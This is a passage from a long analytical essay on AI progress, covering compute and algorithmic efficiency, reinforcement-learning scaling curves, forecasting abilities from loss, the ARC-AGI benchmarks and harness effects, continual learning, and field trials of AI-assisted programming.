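The last column is there because the models with the most compute aren't always the best. Epoch AI points out that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which is growth of at most 1.55 times a year. Compute's share therefore falls by half or more if we count the best models instead of those with the most compute.

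The efficiency estimates vary even more. A 2024 study put the gain at 2.83 times a year, or about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, though a later critique argued that the total might be about ten times too high. Ho and colleagues estimated 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. They measured how much capability extra compute added within each generation of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stayed the same. They attributed to algorithms the frontier progress that compute couldn't explain.

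The result depends heavily on the generation of Llama used. The first gives a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their central estimate is that capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The actual rise was 0.55, so algorithms, which here include better training data, could account for less than a fifth of the progress or for nearly all of it.

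Even an exact figure wouldn't show what would have happened with less money, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs or serving users. If OpenAI's budget had stayed flat, its algorithms would probably have improved more slowly too, so the table understates what compute contributed. Causation also runs the other way, since investors paid for larger data centres partly because earlier models had turned out well.

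### Algorithms that need a big computer

In the sum above, an algorithmic improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at any scale. Suppose instead that a new algorithm is 10 times as efficient as the old one in small training runs and 100 times in large ones. The invented figures below show effective compute, with the old algorithm's small run set to 1.

| | Small run | Run with 1,000 times the compute |
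|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 1 | 1,000 |
| New algorithm | 10 | 100,000 |

More compute alone gives a factor of 1,000, and the new algorithm alone gives a factor of 10. Together they give 100,000 rather than the product, 10,000, and the extra factor of 10 can't be attributed to either one alone.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that much real algorithmic progress helps more at larger scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Most other improvements they tested seemed to help by about the same small factor at every size. In small runs, multiplying the separate gains over the LSTM predicted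 a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance of model size and data gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the total gain that Gundlach's team could reconstruct.

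This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. More careful tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. The two changes kept their majority share when the researchers varied the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% either way, though this tests only one source of error.

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older design newer models are compared with. Many recent Transformers use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that it always doubles efficiency compared with an ordinary Transformer. Under that assumption, a series of such models trained with ever more compute shows no algorithmic progress relative to ordinary Transformers, but progress of about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. A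 forecaster who assumed that the 63% rate would continue after compute stopped growing would be crediting algorithms with some of the progress that came from compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. OpenAI then released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and many people were disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 came out a few months later and was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, though Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute.

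There is good evidence that extra pretraining still brought the usual gains in GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, uses eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta released all eight within eight months, a period short enough for algorithms to have changed little. GPT-4.5 did about as well as this trend predicted, or better. The comparison assumes that scores rise with compute at the same rate for OpenAI's models as for Meta's.

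The more likely explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its money. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful ones more likely. Around September 2024, developers learned to use this method to train reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods allowed a developer to cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. As a rough illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on later training. The saving differs between benchmarks.

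Long reasoning uses more inference compute, which offsets some of that saving. If each answer costs one cent more (an invented figure), a saving of $180 million is gone after 18 billion answers. Whether the new method is cheaper overall therefore depends on how much people use the model.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training data, and was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still seems to have risen, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, though both figures are based on press reports and projections. GPT-5 therefore shows that a better model doesn't always need a bigger final training run, but it is consistent with progress costing more each year.

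Progress from this kind of training soon takes much more compute. By one estimate, developers are increasing the compute they spend on it tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total compute budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

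### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Loss in pretraining can keep falling slowly for a very long time, but a success rate can't go above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute. R<sub>0</sub> is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that R approaches. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which R is halfway from R<sub>0</sub> to A, and B is how steeply R rises.

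Suppose a model starts out solving 30% of the problems, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. At C<sub>mid</sub> it solves 45%. Ten times as much compute raises that to about 57%, and another tenfold increase raises it to just under 60%. Under Altman's logarithm, the second increase would also have added 12 points.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor-hours to learn what determines A and B. Their largest run used 100,000 processor-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. The recipe's ceiling was 61%, give or take about 2 points.

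But the ceiling depends on the recipe and the model. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in a single step of the calculation raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling, although progress was slower at first. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. When a curve flattens, a developer can often move to a higher one, but the old curve doesn't show where the next one will be or how much it will cost to find.

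The flattening can also be hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve and a straight line, both against the logarithm of compute, to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The fits were often almost identical. When the researchers continued training to step 350, a model that had practised only maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one that had practised maths and programming levelled off.

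Khatri and colleagues mostly tested their models on new problems from the same maths collection the models had practised on. The Berkeley experiments also tested other subjects, so they come close to the training experiment that could distinguish one general ability from many separate ones. Cheng and colleagues gave the same 48,000 maths problems to two models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's practice improved its programming but not everything else.

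This mixture of gains and losses is hard to explain by either a single general ability or wholly separate abilities. The models were small by current standards, so larger ones might transfer more.

### Solving more problems or the same ones more often

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly have solved both, and the trained model can solve only one.

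Cheng and colleagues often found that trained models did better than the originals at maths with one attempt but worse with 1,024. But on a planning task called BoxNet, maths practice raised Qwen's success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

Across 240 questions, maths training reduced the average number of different approaches Qwen used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet about one in eight of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. This doesn't prove that the model had learned something new, because the original model might have used the same approach if given more attempts.

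The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have a model make more attempts at a problem. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that on a programming test, models with more training compute also benefited more from extra attempts. Training and inference compute are therefore partly complements. But extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one. A computer can check a program by running it, but it can't check a business strategy this way.

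### Predicting an ability from the loss

Developers want to know which abilities a larger model will have before they pay for it. Since loss is predictable, the natural method is to predict the loss first and then use it to predict the abilities.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On some of the others, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no trend or stayed flat before a sudden jump. The researchers also found that, on a test of conversational question answering, one training dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

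Some of the irregularity came from how people ran the experiments. Scores on BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to show no trend in one set of models, but only because the models' losses were too similar. A trend appeared in a set with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome many of the problems, so the 39% figure describes the practice they examined and isn't a limit on what anyone could predict.

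The most direct reply came from Apple a few months later. Krajewski and colleagues skipped the loss and predicted accuracy from training compute:

−log Q = A / C<sup>α</sup>

Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 50%, ten times the compute raises its score to about 65%, and another tenfold increase raises it to about 76%.

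They fitted this law to smaller models and used it to predict the results of larger ones with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error across the 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school maths problems. The predictions were much better than one would expect from the 39% figure.

The two results can be reconciled. Apple's researchers kept the mixture of training data and the ratio of data to model size fixed. They also fitted the law without results within 5 points of chance, so it can forecast an ability only after smaller models have begun to show it, which they haven't before a sudden jump. Forecasting to 6.7 times the compute also means looking only about 14 months ahead if compute grows fivefold a year. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts on one benchmark from models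 with a hundredth of the target's compute, which at the same growth rate would be nearly three years ahead if the training recipe didn't change.

Lourie has since become more optimistic about small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with a few million parameters, provided that researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They couldn't detect the law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but could estimate it accurately with 256. They also rely on earlier work which found that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as the training data stays the same, even if nobody can predict those abilities.

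Developers constantly change their data and train their models further after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this further training can substantially shift performance on a task while pretraining compute stays the same. The forecasts are therefore most accurate when a developer repeats known methods, with similar data, at a larger scale. That makes them useful for planning one training run but much less useful for predicting AI five years from now.

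### Paying for practice

In reinforcement learning, a model practises in a setting that developers call an environment. For programming, the environment might be a copy of a real software project with a fault in it and automatic tests that show whether the model has fixed the fault. For accounting, it might be a simulated company with invoices, a spreadsheet program and a way to check the final accounts. Developers also pay experts to write difficult problems, example answers and marking guides, especially where a computer can't check the work by itself.

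Epoch AI says the supply of good environments and training data may limit how fast developers can scale up this kind of training, because people have to design them. More chips let a model practise more often in an existing environment, but people still have to define what counts as, for example, a good audit.

As an invented example, suppose a developer pays experts $1 million to build a training environment for one skill and spends another $1 million on compute to train on it. Covering 1,000 skills costs $2 billion. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls only to $1.1 billion, because the experts cost as much as before. Someone who forecasts capability from the price of compute alone would expect much faster progress than this developer could afford.

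This spending fits Epoch AI's "contingent world", in which developers pay for each skill separately, though it doesn't rule out a general ability. The Berkeley results also fit that world, at least for the 5,000 programming problems.

The amount of practice a model needs for each new skill would be better evidence. If a model trained in 100 fields needs far fewer examples to become good at the next one, the earlier spending has bought something general. If it needs as many as it did for the first field, developers have been buying skills one at a time. Companies that build training environments for several industries could measure this now by recording how much practice a model needs in each new field to reach the same standard.

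### Marcus and Hooker on scaling

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law of computer chips arguably did, and that predicting words isn't the same as understanding them. He repeats the argument in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025). In February 2025 he concluded that "pure scaling" had failed to produce artificial general intelligence, and that AI would probably need new ideas.

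He was right that OpenAI wouldn't reach GPT-5 just by building bigger clusters and gathering more data. But the evidence since then doesn't support his claim that there were signs of data and compute scaling hitting a wall. GPT-4.5 performed about as well as the Llama trend predicted, and the best ECI scores have kept rising at about the same rate.

Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as scaling. Marcus means adding data and processors to the same method. Altman's formula counts all the resources used to train and run a model, so it includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning. On that broader definition scaling has continued, but the claim is harder to test because a defender can always point to whichever kind of spending is working at the time. In 2020, nobody could have used the loss curve to predict the gains from reinforcement learning.

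Marcus also predicted that extra reasoning time would help mainly in maths and programming, where a computer can produce large amounts of checked data, and would be unlikely to be enough for the open-ended real world. The first prediction has held up fairly well so far, since Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in maths and programming, and training on maths improves performance on other tasks unevenly. The second was too strong if he meant that models would manage only short, tidy problems, since Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, although that figure is uncertain and comes mostly from software work.

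His complaint that models still make things up is harder to assess. He cites individual mistakes by systems such as Grok 3, including an earthquake that never happened. These show that the problem existed in early 2025, but testing whether spending has reduced it would require error rates on the same questions over several years. He also expected a major financial correction, "possibly soon". The largest companies have instead raised their capital spending, which shows that they remain confident but not that they will get their money back.

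The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too quickly for a fixed number of FLOP to identify the most capable or dangerous models. Part of her evidence was that small new models had outperformed much larger old ones.

Results since then mostly support her. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> three years later, less than a hundredth as much. But compute still matters. Among models with the same recipe, such as the Llama 3 family, those trained with more compute do better, and a developer with a better recipe can use it in a larger training run.

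The smaller developers may not get the full benefit of the sixfold gain either. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than computer hardware did.

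## Whether AI systems learn new skills in unfamiliar settings

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence if developers knew about the task in advance, because they can "buy" that skill with training data or built-in knowledge. With enough practice, even a slow learner can become very good at one task. Chollet would rather measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

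A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and always copy the move from the most similar one. With enough stored situations it would play superbly, but it would be useless at other games, and more data wouldn't make it better at learning them. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were rather like this. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

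Chollet's definition, leaving out some details, is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the parts of a good solution that the system has before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to differ from the simplest one that would have worked during training. The difficulty is close to zero for a robot that trains and works in the same warehouse, but much higher if it then has to work in one with stairs. Chollet also weights each task by how much we value skill at it.

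Suppose programs A and B both reach a skill of 1 at a new card game. In this invented example, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and both programs start with priors of 0.1, but A needs experience of 0.3 and B needs 1.5. A scores 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and B scores 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38. By this definition, A is four times as intelligent as B on this task, although they play equally well.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's formula, they depend on the shortest possible programs. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, also questions whether everything we mean by intelligence comes down to efficiency at acquiring skills. Chollet says that many definitions may be valid and that his applies only to a chosen range of tasks. Within that range, his definition still produces a single number. He disagrees with the quantity view mainly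 about what raises that number, since extra training data can increase skill and experience together while leaving intelligence unchanged.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas that people seem to have very early in life, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. This is meant to keep test-takers' prior knowledge roughly equal.

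For years, larger language models did little to raise scores on the 2019 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a 2020 competition with 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, test-time training, in which a program adjusts its parameters while working on the test puzzles, reached 53.5%. Reasoning models then improved quickly. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%. It also scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 set whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the 2019 puzzles. Language models that don't reason before answering still did poorly on the 2019 set in March 2026, so pretraining alone hadn't been enough.

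Some of this skill may come from extensive training on similar puzzles, as Chollet warned. Developers can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation found a hint of such training in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the colour code ARC uses. Its training data evidently included ARC puzzles, though we can't tell how much this helped.

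The third test, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to discover what she controls, what stops her and what her goal is. Later levels combine what she learned in earlier ones. Only 25 games are public. The foundation made the 110 hidden games harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so that practising on them would help less.

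The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and an AI system needs a, the system gets (h/a)<sup>2</sup> for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights from 1 to 5. An agent that matches people on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last two scores

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 0.15

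or 15%, although it finished three of the five levels.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at ARC-AGI-3's launch, 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a top score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from the first version of the results, which used a stricter human baseline. Inefficient play wasn't the main reason the scores were so low, since an agent that finished only the first, easy level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7%.

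The scores then rose quickly. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%.

### What the model remembers between moves

Both of Astra's results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features, built by OpenAI for its own models, that keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. The table gives the score and total cost on the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

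| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Spending more didn't improve results here, since the most expensive runs were among the worst. In the standard harness, more reasoning effort did help, at least from "low" upwards, but the run with the most effort was also the cheapest.

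OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

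This gives the situated view some support, because the same trained model was a mediocre or an excellent player depending on what it could remember. An advocate of the quantity view will answer that people keep their memories between moves, so the official harness was hiding an ability the model already had. Thelen's babies are a fair comparison, because they had the ability to make stepping movements but could use it only in some settings, such as in warm water but not on a table.

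It matters a lot whether the helpful setting contains knowledge of the task. Researchers at Duke University studied a few of the public games before building a harness, so they had done much of the learning themselves. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's memory features contain no strategy for these games, and Astra did well on nearly all the hidden games when using them. Chollet made a similar distinction in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

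Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers warn Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. But ARC Prize says the second harness changes what the model remembers and doesn't tell it how to play. The 62.7% score is still better for comparing companies, though the 99.9% is probably closer to what a customer using OpenAI's own features would get on games like these.

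### How much the rise proves

Alberto had extended the trend after GPT-5.6 Sol and said that AI would saturate the test by the end of the year. With OpenAI's features, it did so in September. This gives some support to forecasting by extending trends, but it is less clear that compute drove this trend. If training compute grew at its usual fivefold a year, it little more than doubled between March and September. Something else must have changed too, probably the way developers trained the models.

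The squared scoring also exaggerates some kinds of progress. An agent that finishes every level with four times as many actions as people scores about 6%. If it halves its actions it scores 25%, and if it halves them again it scores 100%. Steady improvement in efficiency could therefore look like a sudden jump. Most of the rise, though, seems to have come from models understanding more games, since ARC Prize found that the best models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people.

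Astra's efficiency is the most impressive part. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans as it played, which a program that only looked up stored moves couldn't do on hidden games.

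The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness on games that are supposed to be harder than the public ones, so even there it may well have done better than most people.

Astra is a better learner than the typical person when measured by actions, but about twenty times worse when measured by cost. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The scoring ignores how long a player thinks between actions. In 2019, Chollet listed computing, time, energy and risk as other things a measure of efficiency might count. So even skill-acquisition efficiency doesn't give one ranking until we choose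 which resource to measure.

Pluralists can also argue that developers' spending produced skill at unfamiliar puzzle games, not a general ability to learn. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games became public. The Decoder compared the model's results on ARC-AGI-3 with those on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, and Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect these results if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on many similar games, though one person's benchmark can't settle the matter.

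Chollet's formula would count such training as priors and give the model less credit for what it learned during the test. The ARC-AGI-3 score has no term for priors. The foundation tries to control for them by hiding its games and making them unusual, but it can't know how many other games a company has generated for practice. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it learns quickly within a game, but much weaker evidence about its intelligence in Chollet's sense.

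Failures are also hard to interpret. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which reports a competition score of 16.53 on hidden games, argues that success at these games depends on perception, not planning. The foundation had ruled out perception as the limiting factor because Opus 4.6 could play one game almost perfectly through the same interface once it had the right strategy. One game seems too little evidence for that conclusion, since a model might read one game correctly and misread another. If perception is often the obstacle, a low score partly measures how well a model reads a large grid of numbers.

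Human reasoning depends on familiar material, though perhaps less than AI reasoning does. People in the card experiment did much better with stamps and envelopes than with letters and numbers. The foundation therefore makes another doubtful comparison when it writes that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject while human reasoning does not.

Chollet has been a harsh critic of the industry. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints his older remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by five to ten years. ARC Prize's report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, is much more positive. It describes the model as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not as general intelligence, because the games are small and closed and always respond to the same action in the same way. ARC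 Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation, where nobody has fixed the goal in advance.

### Children and the amount of practice

The developmental psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik compared models with children more directly in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They asked children, adults and language models which object they would use to draw a circle without a compass. Most people associate rulers with compasses, but a teapot has a round base that can be traced. Children usually chose the useful object, and the models of the time did so less reliably. The researchers suggested that text and images alone might not be enough for this sort of innovation.

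That was a reasonable conclusion in 2023, but we can't assume it holds for models like Astra, which have since had a lot of practice at acting and seeing what happens. The ARC games can't replace such experiments, because they penalize exploration. The young children in Liquin and Gopnik's game gave up points and learned the rule better than adults did. On ARC-AGI-3, a child who used twenty extra actions to find out what everything does would score lower than an adult who headed straight for the exit.

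Children still learn from far less language than AI models do. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or very roughly a trillion words, which is about 10,000 times as much. The ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because a child also learns from sights, sounds and touch, and starts with what evolution has provided. But these advantages probably don't explain the whole difference.

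Astra's results don't contradict this, because a language model learns in two ways. Training changes its parameters slowly and takes an enormous number of examples. Within a single task, the model can also learn from what it has just read or tried without changing its parameters, which can be very fast. The comparison with a child's vocabulary is about training, while the ARC-AGI-3 score reflects learning within a task.

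### Learning that lasts

A model usually loses what it learns during a task once the task ends. Its parameters are normally fixed after deployment, so it starts each task knowing only what it knew at the start of the last one, plus any notes someone gives it. A new employee who spends a morning learning how the office accounts work will remember it the next day, and in six months she will be much better at her job. This difference is the basis of the continual-learning objection, which applies even to a model that learns faster than people within a single task.

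ARC-AGI-3 was not designed to test whether a system gets faster at learning new games as it plays more of them. A model can carry its notes from level to level, but only within one game. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence makes the same simplification by letting the system start each task afresh, although he says it could be extended to lifelong learning. A more direct test would give a system fifty unfamiliar games in a row, let it keep its notes, and check whether it learned the fiftieth faster than the first.

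Notes may be enough for many jobs. In OpenAI's experiments, a model did much better when it could keep its own reasoning, and a longer-lasting record might help in the same way over weeks of work. But notes have to stay short enough for the model to read, and some skills are hard to write down, as the Dreyfus brothers argued about expert drivers. The alternative is to keep training the model's parameters on what happens at work. This is hard because new training can damage old skills, and a company that has tested a model for safety may not want it to change every day.

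David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will soon have learned most of what human data can teach them in fields such as mathematics and programming. They propose scaling up experience, with agents that learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. The agents' goals would be tied to measurements such as a student's exam results or a person's heart rate. As an example of what experience can add, they cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

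Developers have since built a large part of this. They train models by trial and error in simulated workplaces, and models now explore unfamiliar games well. Agents that keep learning for years after release are less developed, and they matter most to the continual-learning objection.

Silver and Sutton's programme could succeed without raising intelligence as Chollet defines it. In his definition, a system is less intelligent the more experience it needs to learn a skill, so he would call one that needed 100 million attempts to become an excellent accountant a poor learner. If the developer had already paid for that practice, an employer with ordinary accounts to prepare wouldn't mind until the tax rules changed and the system needed another few million attempts to learn the new ones.

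## Whether test results carry over to real work

Higher test scores should bring roughly proportionate gains wherever people use a model if capability is an amount that the model carries from one setting to another. If capability depends on the setting instead, the same model should help a great deal in some workplaces and hardly at all in others.

Disappointing results at work can have several causes, not all of which support the situated view. Suppose a company buys an AI system to prepare its accounts, but the accounts are finished no sooner than before. The system may be unable to value leases correctly, even with all the relevant information (missing skill). It may be good at valuing leases but not know that the company renegotiated one in March, because only a manager remembers this (missing context). Or the system may prepare the accounts in an hour, but a director takes three weeks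 to sign them (a slow organisation). Missing skill is compatible with the quantity view, since the next model may have it. The situated view predicts failures from missing context. Delays caused by a slow organisation are weak evidence about intelligence either way.

### Programmers with and without AI

Most of the field evidence comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real jobs on projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI for each job. Jobs took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

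The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut completion time by 18% for the ten people who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some jobs because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. If this programmer also had a job that took 2 hours either way, and submitted only that one, the trial would find no effect, although AI would have cut the total for both jobs from 22 hours to 4. Lower pay than in the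 first trial may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some programmers had trouble reporting their hours because they did other work while an agent was running.

Company records avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews. The monthly average per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

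Some of this rise might have happened without AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their preferred estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Starting to use AI added about 12%, and the rest came with accumulated use. In the fitted formula, output rises with the logarithm of the number of lines a developer has had AI write, by about 6% for each tenfold increase in lines. This resembles Altman's formula, with practice in place of compute. But productive developers also accumulate more lines, so practice may not have caused all of the gain. Other methods put AI's average effect since adoption between 14% and 42%, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance.

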